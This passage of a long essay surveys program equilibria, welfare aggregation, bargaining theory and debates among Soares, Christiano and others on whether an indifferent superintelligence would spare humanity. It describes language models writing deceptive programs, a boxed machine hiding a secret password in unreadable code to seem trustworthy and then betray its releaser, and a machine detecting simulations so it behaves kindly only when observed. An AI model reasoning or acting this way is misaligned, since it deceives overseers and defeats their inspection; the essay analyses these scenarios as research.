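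Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". The agents would need a reliable way to exchange source code. An agent that could show a false copy of its code, or change it afterwards, would be like Gauthier's cheat.

### Programs by language models

Language models can write and read programs, so researchers can now study what happens when models do both tasks instead of logicians. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs instead of moves. They tested how well the models could predict and classify other programs' strategies, then let them play in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some aimed only at the highest payoff, and others were deceptive.

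The deceptive strategies matter because a language model usually predicts what a program will do without proving it, much as a human programmer would. Another model may be able to write code that misleads it. FairBot, which relies on proof, can't be misled this way, but it misses many chances to cooperate with programs whose behaviour is obvious to any reader but hard to prove. The tests date from December 2025, and newer models may be better at reading code or at disguising what it does.

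### Too many equilibria

Programs can enforce other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a result similar to the folk theorem for repeated games. Each player has a minimum payoff, which she can get even if the other player tries to keep it as low as possible. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players can reach by acting independently, with or without randomising, as long as each player gets at least her minimum. Kalai, Lehrer and two colleagues later proved a similar theorem for players who can also randomise jointly, for example by following the same coin toss.

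In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimum is 1, because a player can guarantee that much by defecting. Suppose the row player cooperates with probability *x* and the column player with probability *y*. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the row player's expected payoff is 1 − *x* + 2*y* and the column player's is 1 − *y* + 2*x*. Here are some of the possible equilibria.

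| *x* | *y* | Row player gets | Column player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

To enforce the third row, both players submit a program that checks whether the two programs' code is identical. If it is, the program cooperates with probability 0.6 when playing for the row player and with certainty when playing for the column player. Otherwise it defects. The column player may think it unfair that she gets half as much as her opponent, but if she submits any other program, she gets at most 1. The first row is also stable, because if both programs always defect, neither player can gain by switching to another.

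The players therefore have to agree on a division before their programs can enforce it. If the row player submits the program for the third row and the column player the one for the fourth, the codes don't match and both players get 1. More flexible programs such as FairBot don't remove this difficulty. Barasz and colleagues found that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games turn those games into coordination or bargaining problems, without showing how to solve them. If there are three players and any two can take a prize and share it, the programs would also have to determine who is left out.

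## How much weight each mind gets when values and beliefs differ

Programs that read each other's code can enforce almost any division of the gains from cooperating, but their owners have to agree on one first. Oesterheld similarly leaves open how to measure the gains that the weights in his compromise between distant agents should equalise. If the right weights could be derived from the requirements of consistent choice alone, an idealised procedure could be impartial without being given how much each mind's interests matter. Economists have looked for such a derivation since the 1950s.

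### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how to rank gambles on behalf of a group. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises of his theorem for a fixed population:

- Each member's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
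- The group's ranking obeys them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better for the group.

Economists call the third premise the Pareto principle. Harsanyi concludes that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, the form Oesterheld borrows for his compromise.

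None of the premises involves adding utilities, but together they lead to a weighted sum. Suppose a group consists of Ann and Ben. Outcome X gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, outcome Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and outcome Z gives each of them 5. A coin toss between X and Y also gives each an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and Z. By the third premise, the group must be indifferent too. Because the group also maximises expected utility, it values the coin toss at the average of its utilities for X and Y. It must therefore value Z at that average. The same argument works for any odds and outcomes, and only a weighted sum satisfies all these conditions.

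If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between X, Y and Z, even though Ben gets nothing in X and Ann and Ben do equally well in Z. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third premise. The coin toss is certain to leave Ann and Ben unequal, but neither of them counts that inequality against it.

The premises require every weight to be positive, but a weight of one in a billion would satisfy them. They also apply only to someone who already wants to rank gambles on a group's behalf.

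### Comparing utilities between minds

Giving each mind equal weight doesn't settle the matter, because utility functions have no natural unit. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last ticket to a concert, and it is worth 1 to each of them on the scales we have chosen. With equal weights, the sum of their utilities is the same whoever gets it. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10, she still makes the same choices, but the sum is now higher if she gets the ticket. Even an interpreter who knew every choice they would ever make couldn't tell which scale was right.

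One proposal sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. *Bayesian social aggregation*, a 2024 article in *Theoretical Economics*, cites a theorem of Brandl's that leads to a rule of this kind. But suppose the only things at stake are whether Ann has soup or a sandwich for lunch and whether Ben lives or dies. After rescaling, Ann's preference for soup counts as much as Ben's preference for staying alive. Most people would reject this because they know roughly how much lunch and death matter to creatures like themselves. They know much less about how much different outcomes matter to an octopus or an alien.

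In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) accepts that these comparisons are ethical judgements. He defines a person's welfare as whatever we ought to maximise when a decision affects only that person, so how far her tastes or happiness count towards it is an ethical question. Comparisons between people then become preferences for some kinds of people over others, such as the healthy over the sick. This preference represents what society gains by healing the sick, not a judgement that they matter less. Hammond derives a sum like Harsanyi's from conditions on consistent behaviour, but that behaviour already follows an ethical norm. He also treats it as an ethical question whether the sum should include foreigners, animals and unborn generations.

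### Utility and well-being

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if we can compare people. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi adds up numbers that represent preferences among gambles, and the two sums could rank policies differently. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, because she is cautious about gambling with it. One policy gives two people well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. A utilitarian prefers the first, because its total is 100 rather than 72. Harsanyi's formula adds the square roots, which come to 10 for the first policy and 12 for the second, so it favours the second. That ranking looks more like prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off.

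Greaves replies that the objection assumes well-being already had a numerical scale. We can often say that one outcome is better for someone than another, but it is much less clear what would make one improvement exactly three times as large as another. She argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" was indeterminate between several scales. If so, Harsanyi was free to choose the one that decision theory supplies, and he didn't confuse it with the real one. Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) discusses an earlier reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark concedes that the reply identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it gives Harsanyi the normative support he needs.

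If Greaves is right, an idealised procedure makes no factual error by measuring well-being through choices among gambles. It would still need a way to compare different people's well-being, which Greaves treats as a separate issue.

### Bargaining

Bargaining theory tries to do without such comparisons. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash asked what two rational parties should agree on, given the utilities that each possible agreement would bring them and what each would get without one. The latter pair of utilities is the disagreement point, (*d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>). Nash required that the agreement waste nothing, that it treat parties in symmetrical positions alike, that it not change if we rescale someone's utilities, and that it not change if we remove options the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway. Only one rule meets all four conditions. The parties should choose the agreement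 that maximises the product of their gains:

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Multiplying one party's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the best agreement stays the same.

Suppose two parties can divide 100 dollars, each dollar is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. If the first party takes *x*, the product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 50. Maximising a weighted sum of the gains would not single out this split, because every division has the same total when the weights are equal, and the party with the larger weight gets everything when they are not.

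Now suppose the first party has an outside offer of 40 dollars. The disagreement point is (40, 0) and the product is (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 70. Each party gains 30 over what it would have had without a deal, but the final division is 70 to 30. The division is the same whether the 40 comes from hard work, inheritance or military force.

Nash's rule can also favour people who need the money less, because those who need it more have more to lose from a failed negotiation and so settle for less. Suppose neither party has an outside offer, and the second party is poor, so her first few dollars matter most to her. If her utility is the square root of what she gets, the product of the two utilities is highest when she gets about 33 dollars and the first party gets about 67.

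In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. In the first two examples, this gives the same divisions as Nash's rule. The two rules differ if, for instance, the second party has no use for more than 50 dollars. Nash's rule still divides the money equally, since nobody would have chosen the lost options. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the first party could hope for 100 dollars and the second for only 50, so they get about 67 and 33. The parties could reasonably disagree about which rule is fairer, and would then have to bargain over which one to use.

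The outcome also depends on how many people share power. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a model in which 10 billion people care about their own basic needs, about private luxuries and, very slightly, about flourishing civilisations that everyone values. If one person controls all 100 trillion dollars, or if everyone has an equal share but they can't coordinate, nobody spends anything on the civilisations. If people with equal shares can coordinate, they spend 99 trillion dollars on the civilisations, because each dollar a person gives up brings 10 billion dollars of spending on something she values. People's values are the same in all three cases. Forethought adds that the result fails for some plausible utility functions, and that people might share a bad goal, such as sadism.

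### Threats and commitment races

A party can also improve its position by making the other party's alternative worse. Suppose the first party could inflict a loss of 40 on the second if they fail to agree, at no cost to itself. The disagreement point is then (0, −40), and Nash's rule again gives 70 to 30. In general, as long as the result lies between 0 and 100, the first party gets

$$x = 50 + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

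so an ability to hurt the other party is worth as much as an equally large outside offer. Even if carrying out the threat would cost the first party 10, it gets 65. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the free threat is worth less but still gets the first party about 58.

A threat works only if the other party believes it, and carrying it out would leave both worse off than many agreements they could have made. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on conflict between AIs, argues that even very intelligent agents might fail to reach such an agreement, because a strategy can be best for each agent beforehand, given what it knows, and still lead to an outcome that both regret.

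Suppose each party must commit, without knowing what the other has done, either to insist on 80 dollars or to yield if the other insists.

| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Insist** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. If *p* is the probability that the other party insists, insisting is worth 80(1 − *p*) and yielding is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 20*p*. Insisting is better whenever *p* is below 0.6. If both parties put *p* at 0.5, each expects 40 from insisting and 35 from yielding, so both insist and get nothing.

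Waiting to find out what the other party has done doesn't solve the problem, because a party that learns its opponent has already insisted can do no better than accept 20. So each has a reason to commit first and to avoid letting its demand depend on the other's, which creates a commitment race. The parties in a Prisoner's Dilemma need only a way to ensure mutual cooperation, but here they disagree about which of several efficient outcomes to aim for.

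A natural response is to commit to a fair demand and resist unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. For example, an agent dividing 100 with a greedy party could demand 50 and accept a demand for 80 only 60 per cent of the time. The greedy party would then expect 0.6 × 80 = 48, less than the 50 it would get by being fair. This works if the greedy party considers the policy before making its demand. If it has already committed itself without doing so, it expects 48, the fair agent expects 12, and on average they lose the remaining 40 by fighting.

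The essay argues that the fair policy solves the whole problem only if nearly all powerful agents adopt it or adjust their demands to it. Two agents could accept the same decision theory but differ in their prior beliefs, the evidence they notice and the shortcuts they use. An idealised procedure would need no shortcuts, but its users could still start from different beliefs and would also meet agents that didn't use it. Updateless agents can avoid commitments that come only from not having thought of a better option. But if two of them ignore each other's demands to protect their bargaining power, they face the game of Chicken again.

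Yudkowsky has suggested that agents with different ideas of fairness could make a series of concessions. An agent that thinks 100 each is fair would offer to accept 98 while the other gets 99, then 96 while the other gets 98. The other agent would concede in the same way from its own idea of fairness, until they reached an agreement that was slightly wasteful but better than fighting. Neither could gain by exaggerating what it thought was fair. But an agent that expects its opponent to back down anyway may refuse to take part, because removing the danger of a fight could make the opponent bolder.

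The essay nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because more agents will accept them. But this gives a party only what others would fight for or think worth conceding.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel to show what can go wrong when people disagree about them. Two gentlemen may fight, and the loser will die. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. If a gentleman thinks he will win with probability *p*, the duel is worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*) to him, which is positive when *p* is above 5/6. If each puts his own chance at 0.9, both expect 0.4 from the duel and prefer it to calling it off.

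By the Pareto principle, society should prefer the duel too. But whoever wins, the two men's utilities will add up to 1 − 5 = −4. They agree to fight only because they disagree about who will win and who should win.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement spurious when people make the same choice only because their opposed beliefs offset their opposed values. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some hope it will end the country's old way of life, and think it will. The others love the old way of life and think the bridge will bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that an outsider deciding whether to pay for the bridge should look at people's reasons, which conflict. He concludes that the unanimous vote is no argument for the bridge, though building it may still be a good idea.

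### Mongin's impossibility theorem

The duel is an instance of a general conflict. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered people who each satisfy Savage's axioms, and so have definite probabilities and a utility function. An observer wants to combine their preferences into a ranking that also satisfies the axioms and respects unanimity. If the people's beliefs and values differ enough, the observer can satisfy a weak version of the Pareto principle only by copying one person's probabilities or utilities, which Mongin calls a form of dictatorship. Under the strong version, which is like Harsanyi's third premise, no ranking meets the conditions.

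The duel shows roughly why. By reasoning like Harsanyi's, an observer who respects unanimity must rank options by a weighted sum of the two men's expected utilities, each calculated from that man's own beliefs. With equal weights, the contributions from the two possible states of the world are proportional to

$$\text{first man would win: } 0.9\,u_1 + 0.1\,u_2$$
$$\text{second man would win: } 0.1\,u_1 + 0.9\,u_2$$

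The observer therefore cares nine times as much about whichever man would win as about the other. But Savage's axioms require an outcome to have the same value in every state, so no single utility function can weight the men this way. The problem doesn't arise if the two men have the same beliefs, since their relative weights are then the same in both states, or if they have the same utilities, or if one man's weight is zero.

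Anyone who combines conflicting beliefs and values must therefore give up at least one requirement. Mongin reports that most writers still require the observer to be rational by Savage's standard and drop the Pareto principle. He points out that this choice needs its own defence, because standards that suit an individual may not suit someone who judges on behalf of many.

### Combining beliefs separately

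Gilboa and colleagues weaken the Pareto principle so that society must respect unanimous indifference between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of their outcomes. They prove that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of individual utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted sum of individual probabilities. The two sets of weights can differ. If both sets weight the duellists equally, society gives each man a 0.5 chance of winning and the duel is worth −2 to each, so society prefers that they stay at home.

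Their condition doesn't determine either set of weights, and even agreement about probabilities can be misleading. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls are white, and both people draw a white one. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Each has seen one white ball and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the other person drew one too, so both answer 0.1, and any weighted average of their answers is also 0.1. But the observer, who knows how the game works, can infer from the answers that both balls are white, so the number is certainly even.

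If the two people heard each other's answers, they would work this out too. Mongin mentions Aumann's theorem that people who start from the same probabilities can't knowingly continue to disagree. So idealised agents who talked to one another would disagree only if they had started from different beliefs, and it is hard to say which starting beliefs are right.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses another restriction, which Danan and colleagues introduced. Under this restriction, society respects a unanimous preference only when people's tastes over the relevant outcomes don't conflict. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and every set of probabilities that society takes seriously must be a mixture of ones that its members hold. The paper studies a variant of this restriction.

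### Shifting weights

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the Pareto principle and accepts the consequences. He considers two parties, such as two countries or a married couple, building a machine to act for both. They have different utility functions and beliefs, and each knows what the other believes but isn't persuaded. Critch asks which policies for the machine are efficient, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, when each party judges by its own beliefs and utility function.

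His theorem is that after seeing evidence *o*, an efficient machine chooses the action that maximises

$$w_1 P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2 P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o]$$

for some starting weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. Here *P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) is the probability that the first party gave to the evidence, given the machine's earlier actions, and *E*<sub>1</sub> is an expectation based on the first party's beliefs. The machine judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whichever party predicted the evidence better. If the weights start out equal and something happens to which one party gave a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the ratio becomes 9 to 1. After three independent events of this kind, it is 729 to 1. If the two parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

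In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. With fixed equal weights the robot would always split the cake, and Critch proves that any fixed weights leave at least one of them expecting less than 27. With shifting weights, seeing a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's, so giving it all to Alice scores 9 × 30 = 270 and splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200.

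Critch observes that such a machine would behave as if it were discovering moral facts. It starts out uncertain between two packages, each combining a view of how the world works with a view of what is worth pursuing. Evidence for a package's view of the world also counts in favour of its values. He suggests that people who feel they have learned a moral answer by observing the world may be doing something similar. But the colour of a cake is not evidence of whether Alice deserves it more than Bob. The machine links the colour to who gets the cake only because this lets both of them expect a better deal.

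### Whether this is fair to a mind that was wrong

If Alice and Bob made this agreement freely, Bob has little reason to complain when the cake turns out to be red. He took a bet he thought was good, and would have been annoyed if the robot had refused to let him take it. Critch also has a practical reason for wanting efficient policies. If sharing a machine isn't attractive enough to both sides, they may each build their own and compete.

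But the bet has the same structure as the duel. Whatever colour the robot sees, the utilities add up to 30, whereas splitting the cake would have given a total of 40. If Alice's beliefs are correct, Bob's true expected utility is 0.1 × 30 = 3. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is unobjectionable because tastes can't be mistaken, but that when trade is based on incompatible beliefs, someone may be mistaken. They count a change as an improvement only if some set of beliefs that everyone could share would lead each of them to prefer it. Alice prefers the bet to half a cake only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3, so the bet fails this test.

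Shifting weights are harder to defend for anyone who never agreed to them. A child with false beliefs about medicine hasn't lost a bet, and her pain doesn't matter less because a doctor predicted the course of her illness better than she did. We would want the doctor's beliefs to guide her treatment and her own interests to count in full. The rule of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler allows this because it weights beliefs and utilities separately. A procedure that followed Critch's rule would judge what is good for the child by her own mistaken beliefs, and would give her less weight each time they failed to predict something.

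An agent that needs Bob's consent has a strategic reason to offer him the bet, but one trying to be impartial has to decide whether it owes Bob what he wants given his beliefs, or what would be good for him given the facts. Savage's axioms are compatible with either answer.

### Aggregation as a moral choice

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining many people's preferences only moves the moral decisions somewhere else, often where they are harder to see. Designers of AI systems sometimes hope to avoid these questions by doing so, but someone still has to decide who has a say, how to measure what they want and which rule to use for combining the results. June Ku's formal meta-ethics faces the same choices because it also has to combine many people's values.

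Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl" from a social media site. The picture shows a naked child, but it also documents the horrors of war and has great historical importance. Suppose the program weighs these considerations and gives 3 points to removing the photograph and 4 to leaving it up. A rule that permits anything with a positive score allows both, while a rule that requires the highest score allows only leaving it up. A vote would avoid the scores, but someone would have to decide who could vote. Phan Thi Kim Phúc, the child in the photograph, is still alive, and the designers would have to choose whether her vote should count for more than a stranger's.

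## Minds that have nothing to offer

Someone has to decide who may take part in a vote, but nobody has to decide this for a bargain, because people bargain only with those who can help or harm them. An infant, a cow or a person with a very severe disability may be unable to do either. They can't predict what a powerful agent will do, read its code or punish it afterwards. But they can suffer, so they are the hardest test of whether an idealised procedure would lead an agent to treat other minds well without being told to.

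### Gauthier's exclusion

Gauthier holds that moral principles are principles of rational choice. His constrained maximisers resist the temptation to cheat because others will cooperate only with people who resist it. This gives them no reason to restrain themselves towards someone whose cooperation is worth nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that each party to such a contract must be able to add to what society produces, or at least threaten to disrupt it. Critics object that this may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

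Suppose a strong man and a weak one can each get 2 by working together, or 1 by working alone. The strong man can also get 3 by robbing his partner. If the weak man can foresee the robbery and stay away, the strong man does better by becoming someone who doesn't rob his partners. If the weak man is too trusting to notice, the strong man gets 3 by robbing him and only 2 by being honest. This theory therefore gives a gullible person less protection than a suspicious one, and gives no protection to a person with nothing to offer a partner.

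Gauthier does limit the advantages the strong can use in bargaining. Under his "Lockean proviso", nobody may improve his position by making others worse off. This rules out profiting from past conquests, but according to the encyclopedia, differences in natural ability would still let some people dominate others. The proviso also applies only between people who mean to cooperate, so it doesn't help those nobody wants to cooperate with.

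Defenders of the theory reply that it excludes fewer people than it seems to. Many disabled people already contribute, and many others could if society made adjustments for them. Someone who can't contribute may have a friend who can. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she promises not to harm his dog, Rosko. Jane then has a duty to Rosko, although Rosko has offered her nothing. The agreement doesn't protect a stray dog that nobody loves. Oesterheld's compromise utility function can likewise protect animals if enough of its members care about them.

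### A custom of helping

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has a more ambitious reply, a repeated game in which self-interested people keep up a custom of helping everyone in need, including those who can never help in return.

In a simplified version, a person loses 1 by giving help and gains 5 by receiving it. In a typical year, each able person needs help twice, and is asked for help twice by other able people and once by someone who will never be able to repay anybody. By custom, anyone who refuses a request loses all future help. Following the custom is worth 2 × 5 − 3 × 1 = 7 a year, while an outcast gets 0. So nobody refuses, and the person who can never repay still gets help.

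But a custom of helping only those who can repay would be equally stable, and it would be worth 2 × 5 − 2 × 1 = 8 a year to each able person. This bears on the objection in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* that Vanderschraaf's custom isn't mutually advantageous. The article argues that, in Hume's terms, the custom creates duties of humanity but not of justice.

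*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* considers the objection that a theory based on mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable. A single example of a society that protects them is enough to answer it. Another objection is that such a theory doesn't guarantee their protection. Vanderschraaf's example doesn't answer that one, because the able could have settled on the other custom.

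### Why a rock gets nothing

Gauthier's agents are more or less equal in power. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the papers on idealised and functional decision theory, considered a much more unequal case in 2022. Some people had hoped that a superintelligent machine with no interest in human beings would still leave them a few stars, because agents that follow FDT or a similar theory cooperate with one another. Soares thinks this misunderstands why they cooperate. His argument has four steps:

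1. Such an agent cooperates only when the other party's behaviour depends on whether it does.
2. A weaker party can create this dependence by finding out whether the stronger agent would keep a bargain, and dealing with it only if it would.
3. A weaker party that can't read the stronger agent well enough will act in the same way towards an honest agent and a treacherous one.
4. The stronger agent therefore gains nothing by keeping the bargain, and loses whatever it hands over.

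He illustrates the first step with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent defects against the rock, as PrudentBot does against any unconditional cooperator. The agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if whoever filled them had not tried to predict its choice.

The exception is when other agents care how rocks are treated. Suppose a fraction *r* of the agent's opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. An agent that is kind to rocks always gets 2. An agent that exploits them gets 3 from each rock and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1 + 2*r*. Kindness to rocks is therefore the better policy if fewer than half of the opponents are rocks. Soares accepts this, but points out that we have to weight opponents by what they have to offer. If a machine can take half of the reachable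 universe from one helpless civilisation, agents who object would have to compensate it for giving that up. He doubts they would have that much to offer, or that many of them would object at all.

### The prisoner and the key

Human beings might seem to have more to offer than a rock. Suppose someone has locked up a machine that wants only paperclips, and will release it if it promises humanity half the universe. She can't fully understand its code, but it looks trustworthy, so she gives it a 50 per cent chance of keeping its word. On average, humanity would get a quarter of the universe, which she thinks is better than what it would get from the next machine somebody builds.

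Soares thinks she has made a fatal mistake. Her estimate would be the same for a treacherous machine that looked like this one. Let *h* be the probability that she releases the machine if it would honour the deal, and *t* the probability that she releases it if it would not. If it must hand over a share *s* of the universe, it expects (1 − *s*)*h* from honesty and *t* from treachery. Honesty is better only if

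$$\frac{h}{t} > \frac{1}{1-s}$$

If an honest machine must give her half the universe, it benefits from honesty only if she is more than twice as likely to release an honest machine as a treacherous one. If these probabilities, *h* and *t*, are equal, the machine never benefits from honesty, however small the share it must give her.

The machine has a reason to make itself easy to read, because she might then release it. It has a stronger reason to seem easy to read while hiding something, because it would gain twice as much by betraying her. Soares imagines a machine with a secret password hidden in a part of its code that she can't follow. A more capable alien could find the password, and the machine would cooperate with anyone who had found it. It could then keep its valuable trading partners and still betray her.

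Even if she could read the machine perfectly, she would have to specify what it should do with humanity's half. If she asked it to do "what is good", she would again have to identify human values, and the machine would have no wish to help. Soares adds that anyone who understood artificial minds this well could probably build a benevolent one and wouldn't need the bargain. This is a guess about engineering, and it could be wrong because checking a mind may be much easier than designing one.

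A smaller request makes the inequality easier to satisfy. One star system is roughly 10<sup>−24</sup> of the resources within reach, so *h* would have to exceed *t* by only about that proportion. Soares still expects the machine to refuse. After its release, it could study her brain and the records of her inspection, and might become almost certain that she had looked in the wrong place. Being that sure takes about 80 coin tosses' worth of evidence, which he doesn't think is much for a superintelligence with a star at stake.

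Threats don't help her either, in his view. An agent that gives in to threats invites more of them, so it does better with a policy of ignoring them. To change its behaviour, she would have to be ready to carry out her threat even after learning that doing so would achieve nothing.

### Payment from elsewhere

The argument concerns a bargain between two parties, so one reply is to add a third. Distant civilisations might care about the weak and be willing to give the strong something in exchange for sparing them. This could be an ordinary trade or part of a compromise between agents who never meet.

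Soares finds it plausible that a machine would scan human brains before destroying them, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy the scans. But this relies on the aliens' compassion, which a decision theory doesn't supply. He also asks why benevolent civilisations would spend resources on saving humans when the same resources could produce more happiness in places where friendly machines were already in charge. The reply therefore works only if some powerful agents care about these particular victims, can offer the machine something it wants, and can check that it has kept its side of the deal.

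Another version relies on the machine not knowing whether it is the original or a simulated copy. Humans promise that, if it gives them half the universe, they will later run many simulations of it and reward the generous copies. Soares replies that the machine can compare whole policies. If it takes everything, it gets the whole universe and nobody is left to run simulations. If it shares, it gets half the universe plus a reward of perhaps 1 per cent, or 51 per cent in total.

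In a comment on Soares's later essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests an arrangement that needs fewer resources. In his version, people who kept control of their machines simulate machines that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and give resources to those that behave kindly.

Suppose that sparing humanity takes one trillionth of a machine's resources, and that civilisations that keep control are as common as those that lose it. If each civilisation that keeps control devotes a billionth of its resources to rewards, divided among machines with different goals according to how often each kind arises, then a machine that spares people gets back a thousand times what it gives up. This also meets Soares's first condition, because the simulators can watch what the machine does and don't need to understand its code.

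But this works only if the machine cannot tell a simulation from reality. Soares expects it to notice the difference, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. The machine could, for instance, set itself a calculation that only an enormous computer could finish. It could then be kind in simulations and ruthless outside them. Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans, when they might equally reward success or making molecular corkscrews.

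### Slight kindness

Christiano's main, simpler objection is that even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh what a machine would gain by killing everyone. He estimates that gain at only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would also spend more than that on respecting gods they doubt exist. He knows of no account of how artificial minds form preferences that is convincing enough to make us confident they won't care about people at all.

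Christiano says the preference could also go the other way. A machine might dislike people, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre. During a war between machines, seizing resources a few days earlier could also be decisive, even though it would otherwise make almost no difference in the long run. He thinks such a war is the most likely reason a takeover would end in humanity's death, and puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 per cent.

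Soares thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something like human beings, but he expects it to build a substitute that satisfies this preference better than actual people do. He also believes that making a machine care even slightly about the right thing is almost as hard as making it fully benevolent. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the discussion, later lowered his estimates to around a 40 per cent chance that a hostile takeover kills more than half of humanity, and a 20 per cent chance that it kills over 99 per cent. These figures are rough personal guesses. He gives some weight to slight kindness and to trade with distant agents, but says it would be insane to depend on them.

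Whatever the right figure is, this kindness would come from how the machine was trained or built. It would be part of the machine's utility function, and the decision procedure would only act on it. The kindness would also fall far short of impartial concern, since the machine would spend a trillionth of its resources on humanity and keep the rest.

### Taxing instead of stealing

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a machine that gives no weight to human welfare and that nobody can punish. Like a dictator, such a machine may still gain more by taxing its subjects for many years than by taking everything at once.

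In each period, the machine can steal everything or take a moderate tax. Taxing brings *T* every time. Stealing brings *S* at first, but people then stop producing much, so it brings only *s* in later periods. If the machine values each period δ times as much as the one before, taxing is at least as good when

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta(S-s) \ge S-T$$

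If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, then δ must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a machine to be patient enough, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

He gives two further reasons why the machine might hold back from stealing. If there are several such machines, people can move away from the greediest, so the machines have to compete by stealing less. If a machine has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The machine can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it may pay for them in advance.

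The result depends on *T* being larger than *s*, so the machine must get more from taxing people than it could get without them. Suppose it can replace them with robots that use the same land and energy to produce 40 in every period. Then *s* is 40, and the condition becomes 60δ ≥ 70, which no δ below 1 can satisfy. A more patient machine now has more reason to replace people, because it cares more about the extra 10 it will get in each later period.

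Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why the machine would still need people. Even if it can produce zinc better than they can, it may leave the zinc to them because it has more valuable things to do, such as interstellar engineering. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading, but not that keeping one of them alive is the best use of the resources it consumes. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Most of the remaining horses exist because some people like them.

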